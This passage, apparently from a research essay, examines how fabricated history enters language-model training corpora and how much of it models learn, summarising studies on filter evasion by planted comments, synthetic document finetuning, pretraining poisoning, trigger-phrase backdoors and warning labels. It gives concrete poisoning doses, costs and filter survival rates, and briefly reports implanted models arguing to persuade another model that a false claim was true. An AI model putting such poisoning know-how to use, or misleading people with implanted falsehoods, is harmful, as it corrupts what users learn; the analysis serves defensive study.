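Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often text matching misses reworded content. They searched Olmo 3's training data for restatements of problems from two programming tests and found at least one for 76% of the problems in one test and for every problem in the other. They then ran the methods developers use to remove test questions from training data. The best single method caught 6.5% of the restatements. A combination of MinHash and matching thirteen-word sequences caught 0.09% for one test and none for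 the other. These figures are for programming problems, so we can't infer from them what share of historical retellings would pass, but the software has the same weakness with both kinds of text because it compares wording.

Comparing word sequences also fails to connect a text with its translations. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus of more than a trillion tokens that its developers made by machine-translating text into 36 languages. A false story in the source text could therefore appear in dozens of languages without the versions being matched.

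When software finds a group of near-copies, it also has to choose which one to keep. Ettinger and colleagues kept the one that Common Crawl had captured most recently. This helps when a publisher adds a short correction to a page, because the corrected version replaces the original. But if someone later reposts an April Fool's story without the note that explained the joke, the software keeps the unlabelled copy. For *MoganBert-TR*, the developers compare each new month of pages with the text they already have, which presumably favours the copy crawled earlier.

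### Rewriting by models

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, because cleaner prose makes better training data. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects text planted on a page. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia on pages that had passed all the other filters.

Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of pages, and passages that repeated an earlier question word for word survived in 1.0%. Plain claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived much more often, in 65.3% of 300 rewritten pages. The model had been told only to paraphrase, so dropping a claim was an error. Rewriting also gives a fake the even tone of an encyclopedia, and is likely to remove any spelling mistakes or excited phrasing that might have made a reader suspicious.

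Other rewriting turns pages into exercises. For the second stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues included 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards made from Reddit posts and 8 billion tokens of other generated questions and answers. A flashcard made from the fake caption about the triple-decker train might ask when the train first ran and give the answer "1 April 1952". The card would contain no link to the post, no picture and no replies from people who got the joke.

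Developers compare documents with an outside reference in one step, decontamination, which removes text that matches the questions in standard tests so that test scores aren't inflated. None of the pipelines described here compares documents with an archive or a database of known fakes.

### How much gets through

Graf and colleagues have made the best measurement so far of how much planted text survives the whole process. They studied public comment sections, where visitors can add text to pages that belong to somebody else, and estimated

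P(included) = P(page is open to third-party text) × P(text captured, if the page is open) × P(text not filtered out, if captured)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl collection and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with test passages averaging 37.5 words. The extraction tool kept 71.9% of these passages. They then ran the pages through the Dolma 3 filters. The results below are per million crawled pages.

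| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three shares multiply to 0.055, so the full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents did not change this result. If the developers also rewrote the pages, and two-thirds of the claims survived as in the rewriting test, the figure would fall to about 0.09%.

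Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison shows that comment sections are not a negligible route, but it is loose. It sets a share of crawled pages against a share of a finished corpus, and it counts a page with one planted comment the same as a whole encyclopedia article. The 0.13% is also correct only if somebody has planted text on every page with comments. In a larger sample, only 23% of such pages allowed posting without an account, and counting only those would lower the estimate to about 0.03%.

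Most of the losses have little to do with a comment's content. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment is kept or removed along with the page around it. Ordinary comments survived filtering at a rate of 7.2%, not much above the 5.5% for planted ones. When the researchers repeatedly reworded their test comments based on the filters' results, the survival rate did not improve significantly. One test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter, and the page's quality score was almost 300 times the minimum.

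A page wholly devoted to a fake doesn't depend on someone else's comment section, so the factor of 0.034 no longer applies, although a crawler still has to find the page. The fake is the main text, which extraction tools are designed to keep. The filters are then applied to the fake's prose rather than to someone else's page. If the page is in English, it should also pass the language filter, which removed about 60% of the remaining pages in the comment test. If the other two pass rates stayed the same, the page's chance of surviving the filters would be 0.288 × 0.471, or about 14%.

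That would be roughly a hundred times the estimate for comments, but it is only an illustration. The two pass rates come from pages with comments, and a well-written article might pass more often, while a spam page would pass less often. The measured figures also come from simulated comments in a single open pipeline, and companies with private crawlers and filters may get quite different results. These figures don't show whether text that gets through changes a model, which Graf and colleagues examined by training small models.

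*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could alter training data. The paper covers datasets that consist of fixed captions and links to pictures. If a link's web address lapses, whoever buys it can change the picture. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of the pictures in two large datasets would have cost about $60 a year. They also estimated that false edits could have entered the stored copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, even if editors soon removed those edits from the live site. The researchers altered no data, and they found no evidence that anyone else had used the method on picture datasets.

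Some of this changed after they warned the maintainers. Six datasets now include a hash of each picture, and the most popular download tool can check it. But websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, and the check rejects those too. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

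A matching hash shows that a picture has not changed since the dataset's makers first saw it, but it cannot detect a fake that was there from the beginning. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed waiting a day before completing each stored copy, which they estimated would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. This would work against vandalism but not against Zhemao's articles, which lasted for years. Carlini and colleagues saw no comparable fix for general web crawls, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare them with.

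### Pictures, film and sound

The words around a picture matter even to a model that generates or interprets pictures, because it learns from both together.

Many of these words come from alt text, a short description in a page's code for people who use screen readers. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), the makers of LAION-5B, a dataset that many image generators have drawn on, collected 5.86 billion pairs of images and alt text from Common Crawl pages. Whoever publishes a picture writes its alt text, so if a website described the fake of a balding Prince Philip as "Prince Philip meets Princess Elizabeth, 1939", that description could become the picture's caption in a dataset. A model trained on that dataset could then learn the fake's version of the meeting, including a receding hairline that the prince didn't have.

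Web captions are often poor, and *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that many in LAION-5B read like product descriptions. Developers therefore increasingly use models to write new captions. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), a team at the Chinese company Meituan describes using models to identify any famous people, brands or species in a picture and read any writing in it. Other models then used this information to write captions at four levels of detail. In early experiments described in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the developers used machine-written captions with a probability of 0.8.

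Machine captioning can remove a false caption, because a model given a picture of a man and a girl in 1930s clothes may describe just that. It can also remove a true one, such as "AI re-creation". If the model recognises the man as Prince Philip, the new caption may name him without indicating that the picture is fake. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping some original web captions because they contain knowledge of the world that machine captions often lack. Its examples are the names of plants and cartoon characters, but the same policy would preserve both accurate labels and false dates.

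Sound and film can become text too. Speech recognition software turns a soundtrack into a transcript, and a captioning model can describe individual frames. In an invented example, a generated newsreel shows Mayor Edith Collier opening a tramway in the town of Harwick in 1931. A careful viewer would notice that one spectator has six fingers and that the number on the tram changes between shots. The narrator's voice lacks the hiss of an old recording, and a video generator's logo appears in one corner.

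The transcript might read: "Harwick, the twelfth of May, 1931. Mayor Collier opens the new electric tramway before a crowd of four thousand." A captioning model, given one frame, might write: "Black-and-white film still from the 1930s of a woman in a cloche hat cutting a ribbon beside a tram." Neither text preserves any of the film's signs of forgery, and the caption presents the imitated period as the film's actual date. Because the names and dates are intact, a historian could still ask whether Harwick ever had a tramway, but would need other records to answer.

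Writing in the picture is a partial exception. Text recognition might preserve any misspelling on the tram's destination board, or "Momemnt of Explosion" on the supposed Chernobyl footage. A later rewriting step could correct the spelling and remove the clue.

Scanned documents also lose their physical evidence. Text recognition keeps the words of a forged letter but not the paper, ink, handwriting or stamp, which an examiner would want to see. Ettinger and colleagues collected 238 million PDF files, mainly from academic sites, and converted them to plain text with recognition software. After filtering, these files supplied 13.6% of the tokens in the final mix. Forged letters are probably rare among academic papers. But the filters also dropped files that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. These rules could easily exclude transcribed ledgers, parish registers and passenger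 lists, the records a historian would use to test a suspicious story.

### Generated pictures in image datasets

Developers of image generators have a reason to look for AI-made pictures in their training data. *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022) simulated contamination by mixing generated images into training sets, and found that they could harm models that classify, caption or generate pictures. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, a more recent paper from a developer, reports that even a small proportion of AI images in the training data gave the model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. Training seemed to progress faster at first, but the model then settled into a narrow style that limited how realistic its images could later become.

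The Meituan team therefore built a detector for AI-generated images and removed all the images it flagged from the first two stages of training. This filter is unusual among those described here because it tests where an item came from. The team wanted realistic skin and surfaces, but the detector would also remove a generated "photograph" of Gallipoli if it recognised one.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes using an AI-image detector both to clean the training data and, later in training, to reward the model for pictures that look real to the detector. The pictures the detector misses during cleaning are likely to be the most convincing ones. Pictures from a generator trained this way will probably be harder for similar detectors to find when they appear in a later crawl.

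False captions can also cause screening errors. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) took some of its genuine photographs from two established datasets, after a model had used each picture and its caption to judge whether the picture came from a real scene. The model would have judged a fake captioned as a wartime photograph partly by that false caption.

Other image filters could work against genuine historical pictures. The Meituan team dropped images with a shortest side under 384 pixels, a low score from a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture, or a visible watermark. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also removed files that showed signs of heavy compression. An old scan can easily be small, faded and badly compressed, while a generated scene of the same event is sharp and well composed. Removing watermarked pictures excludes fakes with a generator's logo, but also previews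 with an archive's name. These effects are plausible, but the developers chose and tested their filters for picture quality, so their results don't show how many historical photographs were lost.

Stricter filtering can also damage a model. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* compares training with and without an extra set of filters, which included limits on a picture's shape and brightness. The filtered data gave worse results overall, and the model's score for writing legible text inside pictures fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers left the extra filters out.

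## How repetition makes a model hold a false claim

A model trained on fabricated text also trains on whatever else the corpus contains on the same question. The training loss gives a first estimate of which version the model will learn.

### What the loss predicts

The loss is lowest when a model copies the frequencies in its corpus, as in the earlier example about film of Karl Marx. If a false answer follows the same words *m* times and the true one *n* times, and the model gives the false answer a probability of *p*, the slope of the loss is −*m*/*p* + *n*/(1 − *p*). The slope is zero when

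*p* = *m* / (*m* + *n*) = *f*

where *f* is the false answer's share of the occurrences. The size of the corpus makes no difference. Only the documents that raise the question count.

Suppose 20 genuine documents describe a small miners' strike of 1891, and 200 fabricated ones all date it to 1894. The false year gets a probability of 200/220, or 91%. Suppose also that 200 fabricated documents date the end of the First World War to 1922, and 200,000 documents date it to 1918. The false year then gets 200/200,200, or 0.1%. On the log scale that researchers use for model belief, the true year scores −2.3 for the strike and +6.9 for the war. A model that always gave its most likely answer would get the strike wrong every time and the war right every time.

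This suggests that events with few genuine records may be the most exposed to fabrication. It would take 21 fakes to outnumber the genuine documents about the strike, and 200,001 to outnumber those about the war.

The formula is an idealisation that assumes every document raises the question in the same words and training continues until the loss can go no lower. Real models share weights between contexts, so a model trained on many documents about mining unions may assign 1894 a low probability even if its training data contains almost nothing about this strike.

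A model also has to learn a claim before it can prefer it. The small models in *From Data to Knowledge* missed most of the rarer facts, so neither 20 genuine documents nor 200 fakes would reliably teach them a date. Larger models learn from fewer repetitions, so they may learn both the obscure event and the fake claim.

### Consistent and scattered falsehoods

The example also assumes that the fakes all give the same wrong year. If the 200 documents were split among ten wrong years, 20 for each, every wrong year would get a probability of 9%, the same as the true year. A model that sampled its answers would still be wrong ten times out of eleven, but no single wrong year would stand out.

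Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether real models treat the two kinds of error differently. The experiments used models trained from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another they all followed a single false rule. The score was

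P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution)

A model that copied the corpus's frequencies would score 50%. Models with 86 million weights scored 48.8% against the consistent false rule, and models with 3.08 billion scored 49.3%, so they showed no preference for the truth. The scores against random errors were 59.0% and 56.6%, a small but real advantage for the correct answer that was missing in the smallest models. When the consistent rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models favoured the false version in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they favoured it in 90%.

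Krestnikov found something similar with ordinary prose. In copies of Wikipedia paragraphs, software replaced names consistently, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of genuine and altered text preferred the genuine paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The exception was one false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem. Models preferred the correct answer over that rule's answer in 55.6% of comparisons. Krestnikov could not explain why, but the exception means that consistency alone does not fully explain the results.

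If this carries over to history, an account that invents a new avenger every day to get clicks would do less damage per document than Zhemao's interconnected articles did on the Chinese Wikipedia. But a viral story that people retell faithfully is also consistent, even if nobody planned it.

### Overwriting a known fact

Krestnikov's models were trained on both versions from the start. When developers update a model by continual pretraining, it has already learned an answer that new text has to displace. Churina and colleagues studied this with four models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights from Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

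The researchers trained the models further on passages about 52 facts, written in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, academic articles, forum posts and social media captions. In the false passages, for example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. Each run used up to 12 million tokens, or about 230,000 per fact.

When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. At 90% and 100%, every model gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest. The detailed results for 50% don't support the paper's abstract, which claims that shares of 50% to 100% all flipped over 55% of responses.

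Many answers matched neither the false version nor the correct one. Among those that matched one, the false share was close to what the formula predicts from the new passages alone. In the 3-billion-weight model at 10%, for example, 8% of all answers were false and 64% were correct, so 11% of the matching answers were false. At 50%, the false share of matching answers was between 36% and 51%.

Qwen2.5 had presumably been trained on many thousands of mentions of the capital of France before these experiments began, so it is surprising that 230,000 tokens about Marseille largely displaced what it had learned. Those tokens would have had little effect if every training document counted equally, but they came last and were concentrated together.

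The change also came in jumps, with a model's preference holding steady over a long stretch of training and then switching within a few checkpoints. When all the passages were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but their stated batch size implies about a million. A developer who tested a model shortly before such a jump would see little sign of a problem.

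The new answer did not completely erase the old one. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the researchers could read off which answer ranked higher at intermediate layers. In one model that had learned to call the tiger the fastest animal, the cheetah still ranked higher until about layer 26 of 36, when the tiger overtook it. Copying a clean model's internal state into a late layer restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases.

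Models could also add false details to a false answer. One test question was which supposedly unsinkable ship sank on its maiden voyage in 1912. The researchers gave a model this question with the answer "Lusitania" and asked it to explain. The model wrote that the Lusitania was a White Star liner launched in 1912, which sank on its first trip with the loss of more than 1,500 people. This is the history of the Titanic. The Lusitania belonged to Cunard, and a German submarine sank it in 1915. The model may only have been following the prompt, which supplied the wrong ship, but a reader who found the paragraph elsewhere would see a detailed and confident account.

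The main weakness of the experiment is that the training corpus contained only passages about the tested facts, whereas real updates mix new text with a great deal of other material. The narrow corpus itself damaged the models. Late in training, some models answered "Marseille" and then started asking for restaurant tips. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the 3-billion-weight model's average score fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. Churina and colleagues attribute this drop to the false passages, but the same model's score fell about as much (0.15 to 0.17) in a control run on true passages alone.

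The paper also reports that common, concrete facts shifted furthest towards the false answer, while specialised or time-specific ones were more stable. This is weak evidence against the simple hypothesis, which predicts the reverse, because the paper doesn't count how often each fact appeared in Qwen2.5's original training data and its ranking of individual questions is confusing. The cheetah question is ranked among the "best", yet it is also the paper's main example of a collapsed belief. The common facts may have shifted furthest because their wrong answers, such as "ball" and "tiger", are common words and therefore easy to learn.

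### Thousands of documents about one claim

Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and much more varied text. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on many generated documents that all assume one chosen claim. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The documents averaged about 500 tokens. Generating a full set cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

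The researchers mixed each set with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without them the model brought up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. They sorted the claims into four groups by plausibility:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff, but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
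| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

To find out how much text was needed, they repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to favour the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was already high when the models were asked directly. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

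Some of these documents could be repeats. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and showed the model a smaller set several times, it came to believe the more plausible claims just as much. But belief in an egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 distinct documents replaced 40,000. The makers of the Dolma 3 corpus repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. If the result also holds in pretraining, seven copies of one fluent fake could instill a false claim nearly as well as seven different fakes.

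With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, training on documents from many different prompts worked no better than training on simple paraphrases of the story when the model was asked about the claim directly. It worked much better when the model had to use the claim in wider reasoning. One implanted claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. A model that held this claim deeply would use the higher figure when writing oven software or estimating a bakery's repair costs. Retellings that get past deduplication, such as different people's versions of the Solomon Fairfax legend, supply this kind of variety.

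Stating the claim clearly and keeping it consistent with the rest of the story also strengthened the model's belief. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference.

Before any finetuning, the researchers measured each claim's plausibility by asking the model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to the false option. This probability predicted the finetuning's success fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

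This indirectly supports the idea that fakes can more easily mislead a model about thinly documented events. A model trained on few documents about an event should give a false version of it a higher starting probability than it gives to a false date for a world war. But that probability also depends on how well a claim fits the model's general knowledge, and the researchers did not count documents about each subject either. A direct test would separately vary the numbers of genuine and fake documents about an event, which none of these experiments did.

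### Debates and probes

In one test, Slocum and colleagues had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spend four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the implanted claim was false. Models trained on the documents mostly kept their position, except on some egregious claims. They often tried to persuade Claude that the claim was true, citing supporting details from the invented world. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions gave it up much more often, so a claim learned in training may be harder to argue away than one given in the prompt.

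The researchers also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. No method of lengthening its reasoning consistently reduced its belief in the claims. In one case, the model recalled that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model holds a false claim or only acts as if it does, so the researchers also used probes. A probe is a small classifier, here a logistic regression, whose inputs are numbers from inside the model, called activations. They trained it on the activations from 200 questions with known true and false answers, then applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims outside the egregious group, it classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

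In a stricter test, the team checked whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five conceivable ones about earlier events.

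The model may have "believed" even the falsehoods that the probes caught. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could have picked up traces of that style.

In a follow-up, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then measured how likely the models were to continue a sentence by calling something "real" rather than "fictional", using 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and a made-up Ondari River. The training made the models worse at telling the two groups apart, even though their scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic tests hardly changed. A large volume of invented history might also make a model less sceptical of other inventions, but this result may not carry over because each model's training concentrated on a single falsehood.

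### Which fabricated histories are plausible

Most of the fakes in circulation are more like the claims in the plausible groups than like the inverse cube law. Hardly any genuine document contradicts the stories of Solomon Fairfax in Charleston and Hannelore Kaufmann in Berlin, because neither person seems to have existed. Hardly any contradicts Zhemao's account of the silver mine at Kashin either. These fakes are closest to the claims about events after the cutoff, which nothing in the model's training data contradicts.

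The false biography of Peter Kraus, which placed him in Auschwitz, is more like the claim about Dustin Johnson, because it describes a plausible event that a few reliable records contradict. The supposed film of Karl Marx is probably more like the claim about Roman concrete. Footage of a bearded man giving a lecture looks normal unless the viewer compares the date of Marx's death with the date of the first films, and a model may have learned both dates without comparing them.

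Claims that the First World War ended in 1922 or that the Holocaust never happened are egregious because an enormous record contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that such claims are harder to implant in a model and easier to dislodge. This resistance protects the broad outline of a well-documented event much better than its details. A model could reject Holocaust denial and still repeat an invented biography of a victim.

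These comparisons are inferences. Only one of the four examples in the table, Roman concrete, concerns the distant past. The researchers also trained a finished model, and half of the documents they used were devoted to a single claim. Five million tokens would be less than a millionth of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining. We therefore can't use the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents to estimate how many fakes would have the same effect in a pretraining corpus.

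### Small doses during pretraining

Two groups have planted preferences in pretraining data and checked what remained after later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. The planted text consisted of invented chats in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the side the researchers chose. The chats covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual pairs. For the factual pairs, the assistant always gave the wrong answer, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The researchers used 40 questions about each pair for training and kept 10 for testing.

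The team then trained the models on example conversations and preferred answers, roughly as a developer would. The models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, on both facts and products. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, the largest model replied that Texas covered 121,500 square miles and California 126,500. Texas actually covers about 268,600 square miles and California about 163,700.

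The 0.1% share in this experiment came to 100 million tokens, far more than most fabricated stories could supply. Zhang and colleagues also found that when only 0.001% of the text was planted, a hidden phrase could make the model write gibberish, and this effect survived later training. They did not test false beliefs at that lower share.

Graf and colleagues, who had measured how often planted comments survive filtering, did test preferences at that dose. They took three of Zhang and colleagues' product pairs, such as Boeing and Airbus, and planted short questions and answers that favoured one company. Their largest model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was roughly 520,000 tokens. They tested each model on 20 new questions per pair and recorded how often it favoured the planted company. These are the changes for the largest model, in percentage points,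 compared with a clean model of the same size:

| Planted share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest dose of planted text produced more than half of the largest shift, so a hundred times as much text didn't double the effect. Instruction tuning on example conversations with no planted text then removed most of the effect. The remaining shifts don't rise steadily with the dose, and with so few test questions they may be mostly noise.

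The table covers text that looked like a chat between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also planted the same kind of questions and answers without labels, which is closer to ordinary prose. At a share of 0.1%, this text shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards. This is the most reassuring result in these experiments for anyone worried about ordinary web pages.

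It may not apply to history, however. Whether Boeing is better than Airbus is a matter of opinion, and example conversations may teach a model to treat competing companies even-handedly, but they are unlikely to mention a strike in 1891. The effect of model size is also uncertain. At the highest dose, about 40% of the shift survived instruction tuning in Graf and colleagues' smallest model, compared with under 15% in the two largest. If this trend continued, very large models would be safer, but Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size in models of up to 7 billion weights. The factual errors they planted also survived an additional stage of preference training. But all their planted text was chats, which later training on conversations might preserve better than prose. Neither group planted ordinary prose about historical facts.

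### Why 250 documents is not a threshold

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Because the paper tested a planted behaviour, it does not show that 250 fake pages could make any model hold a false claim about a historical event.

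The behaviour was a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. After training, the models produced normal text until the trigger appeared, and then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 planted documents.

The frequency formula may explain why corpus size mattered so little. The trigger appears only in the planted documents, so no genuine text gives the model a different continuation. With *m* = 250 and *n* = 0, *f* is 1 however much clean text the corpus contains. By contrast, 250 fakes among 200,000 genuine documents about the end of the First World War would give an *f* of only 0.12%, and more clean text about the war would lower it further.

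A model also learns to produce gibberish much more easily than it learns a false history. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, somewhat less than the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' largest model. There, the planted text moved a preference between two companies by about 11 points, and most of the change disappeared after instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues write that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

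An entirely invented person comes closer to the trigger than a world war does. At first, every page about Solomon Fairfax the avenger would have presented his story as true or at least repeated it. The formula would then put *f* near 1 after a handful of pages, although a model would still need enough repetitions to learn the story. Scalawag's investigation added a page explaining that he is a myth, but a simple count of how often his name appears beside his supposed deeds would include that page too.

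## Whether models discount doubtful sources and labelled fakes

A blogger might write that, according to the YouTube channel Liturgy of Fear, Solomon Fairfax spent four years taking revenge on slaveholders. A careful reader learns that the channel tells this story. A language model could learn the same thing, or it could learn the story as fact.

How a model treats a claim can depend on the claim's source as well as how often it appears, because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, including the name of a source. Training also favours using that name to some extent. If one outlet's claims usually agree with the rest of the corpus and another's usually don't, a model that learns more from the first outlet will predict the rest of the corpus better.

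### Learning from a source's record

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this with two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. They finetuned a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights on descriptions of 60 imaginary chatbots, and the outlets disagreed about each one. For example, TechNews might write that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews wrote that it replies with antonyms. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's version, showing which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

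When TechNews had been right 50% of the time, so that neither outlet had the better record, the model gave TechNews's version 60% of the time. When TechNews had been right 75% of the time, the model gave its version for 92% of the new chatbots, and at 90% or 100% it almost always did. This is encouraging, but the test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive.

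A source's record of accuracy can also change how much a model learns from that source later. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They then trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. Separate questions and answers gave facts about each alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Definitions with one tag always agreed with these facts, while those with another tag never did.

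Next, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions and answers. All the definitions were accurate, so the only reason to treat them differently was how reliable each tag had been earlier. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size.

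The team also tested whether the model stored the source of each claim. They trained a probe on activations recorded while the model answered a question, and the probe could not identify which tag had introduced the alias. This suggests that the model had learned some claims more firmly than others without keeping a record of their sources. However, the probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions.

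Other results from these experiments are less hopeful:

- The model partly absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag. It answered new questions about those aliases slightly worse than questions about aliases that had no definition at all.
- When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model learned its false definitions better than the other tag's true ones. Zhemao's invented articles on the Chinese Wikipedia would have had a similar advantage, because they appeared on a site that is usually right.
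- On a test that asked directly for the person's name, definitions with a completely new tag did even better than those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this. If it holds more widely, a fake on a new website might get no discount at all.
- The effect shrank when the model processed more examples in each update, and it almost vanished when it processed the whole dataset at once.

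Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, and they name real training data as the next thing to try.

### Warnings inside the documents

Slocum and colleagues, who implanted false claims such as the one about Roman concrete, used text much closer to ordinary web pages. To test whether credibility mattered, they wrote one version of their documents that attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another that attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third that attributed them to nobody in particular. All three implanted the claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

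This is consistent with the experiments with tags and invented outlets. In those, the training text showed which source was wrong, whereas the documents about Roman concrete all agreed with one another. The sources in the rewritten versions also ranged only from credible to anonymous, and none had a bad reputation. A respected name may add little when nothing else in the training data contradicts the claim.

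The researchers then put warnings at the top of every document. A short one said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one added a summary of the false story and identified the untrue parts. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

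When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimer and correctly labelled the documents false. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it did and learned the claims anyway. Training on documents without warnings also changed the original Llama model's answers, even though it rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic. Being good at spotting AI-written text may therefore do little to protect a model during training.

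Training the model to pretend did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained it on example chats instead of documents. Instructions at the top of each chat summarised the false story, stated that it was false and told the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers removed the instructions after training, the model no longer treated the false claims as true. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

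Similar instructions at the top of a document worked less well. They stopped the model from believing egregious claims and weakened its belief in the others on one test, but only the chat format prevented belief in every category. Web pages reach a corpus as documents. A developer could turn known fakes into chats of this kind, but deleting them would be easier.

### What this implies for an "AI-generated" caption

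Suppose a web page tells the story of Solomon Fairfax under the caption "AI-generated", and the caption survives text extraction. The caption is weaker than any of the warnings in these experiments, because it describes how the item was made but doesn't deny the claim. The archaeologists' picture of a victim at Pompeii is also AI-generated, but it illustrates a real eruption.

The warnings also helped least with plausible claims, which most historical fakes make. A label on a page about an invented avenger in Charleston or an invented child in Berlin would probably do little.

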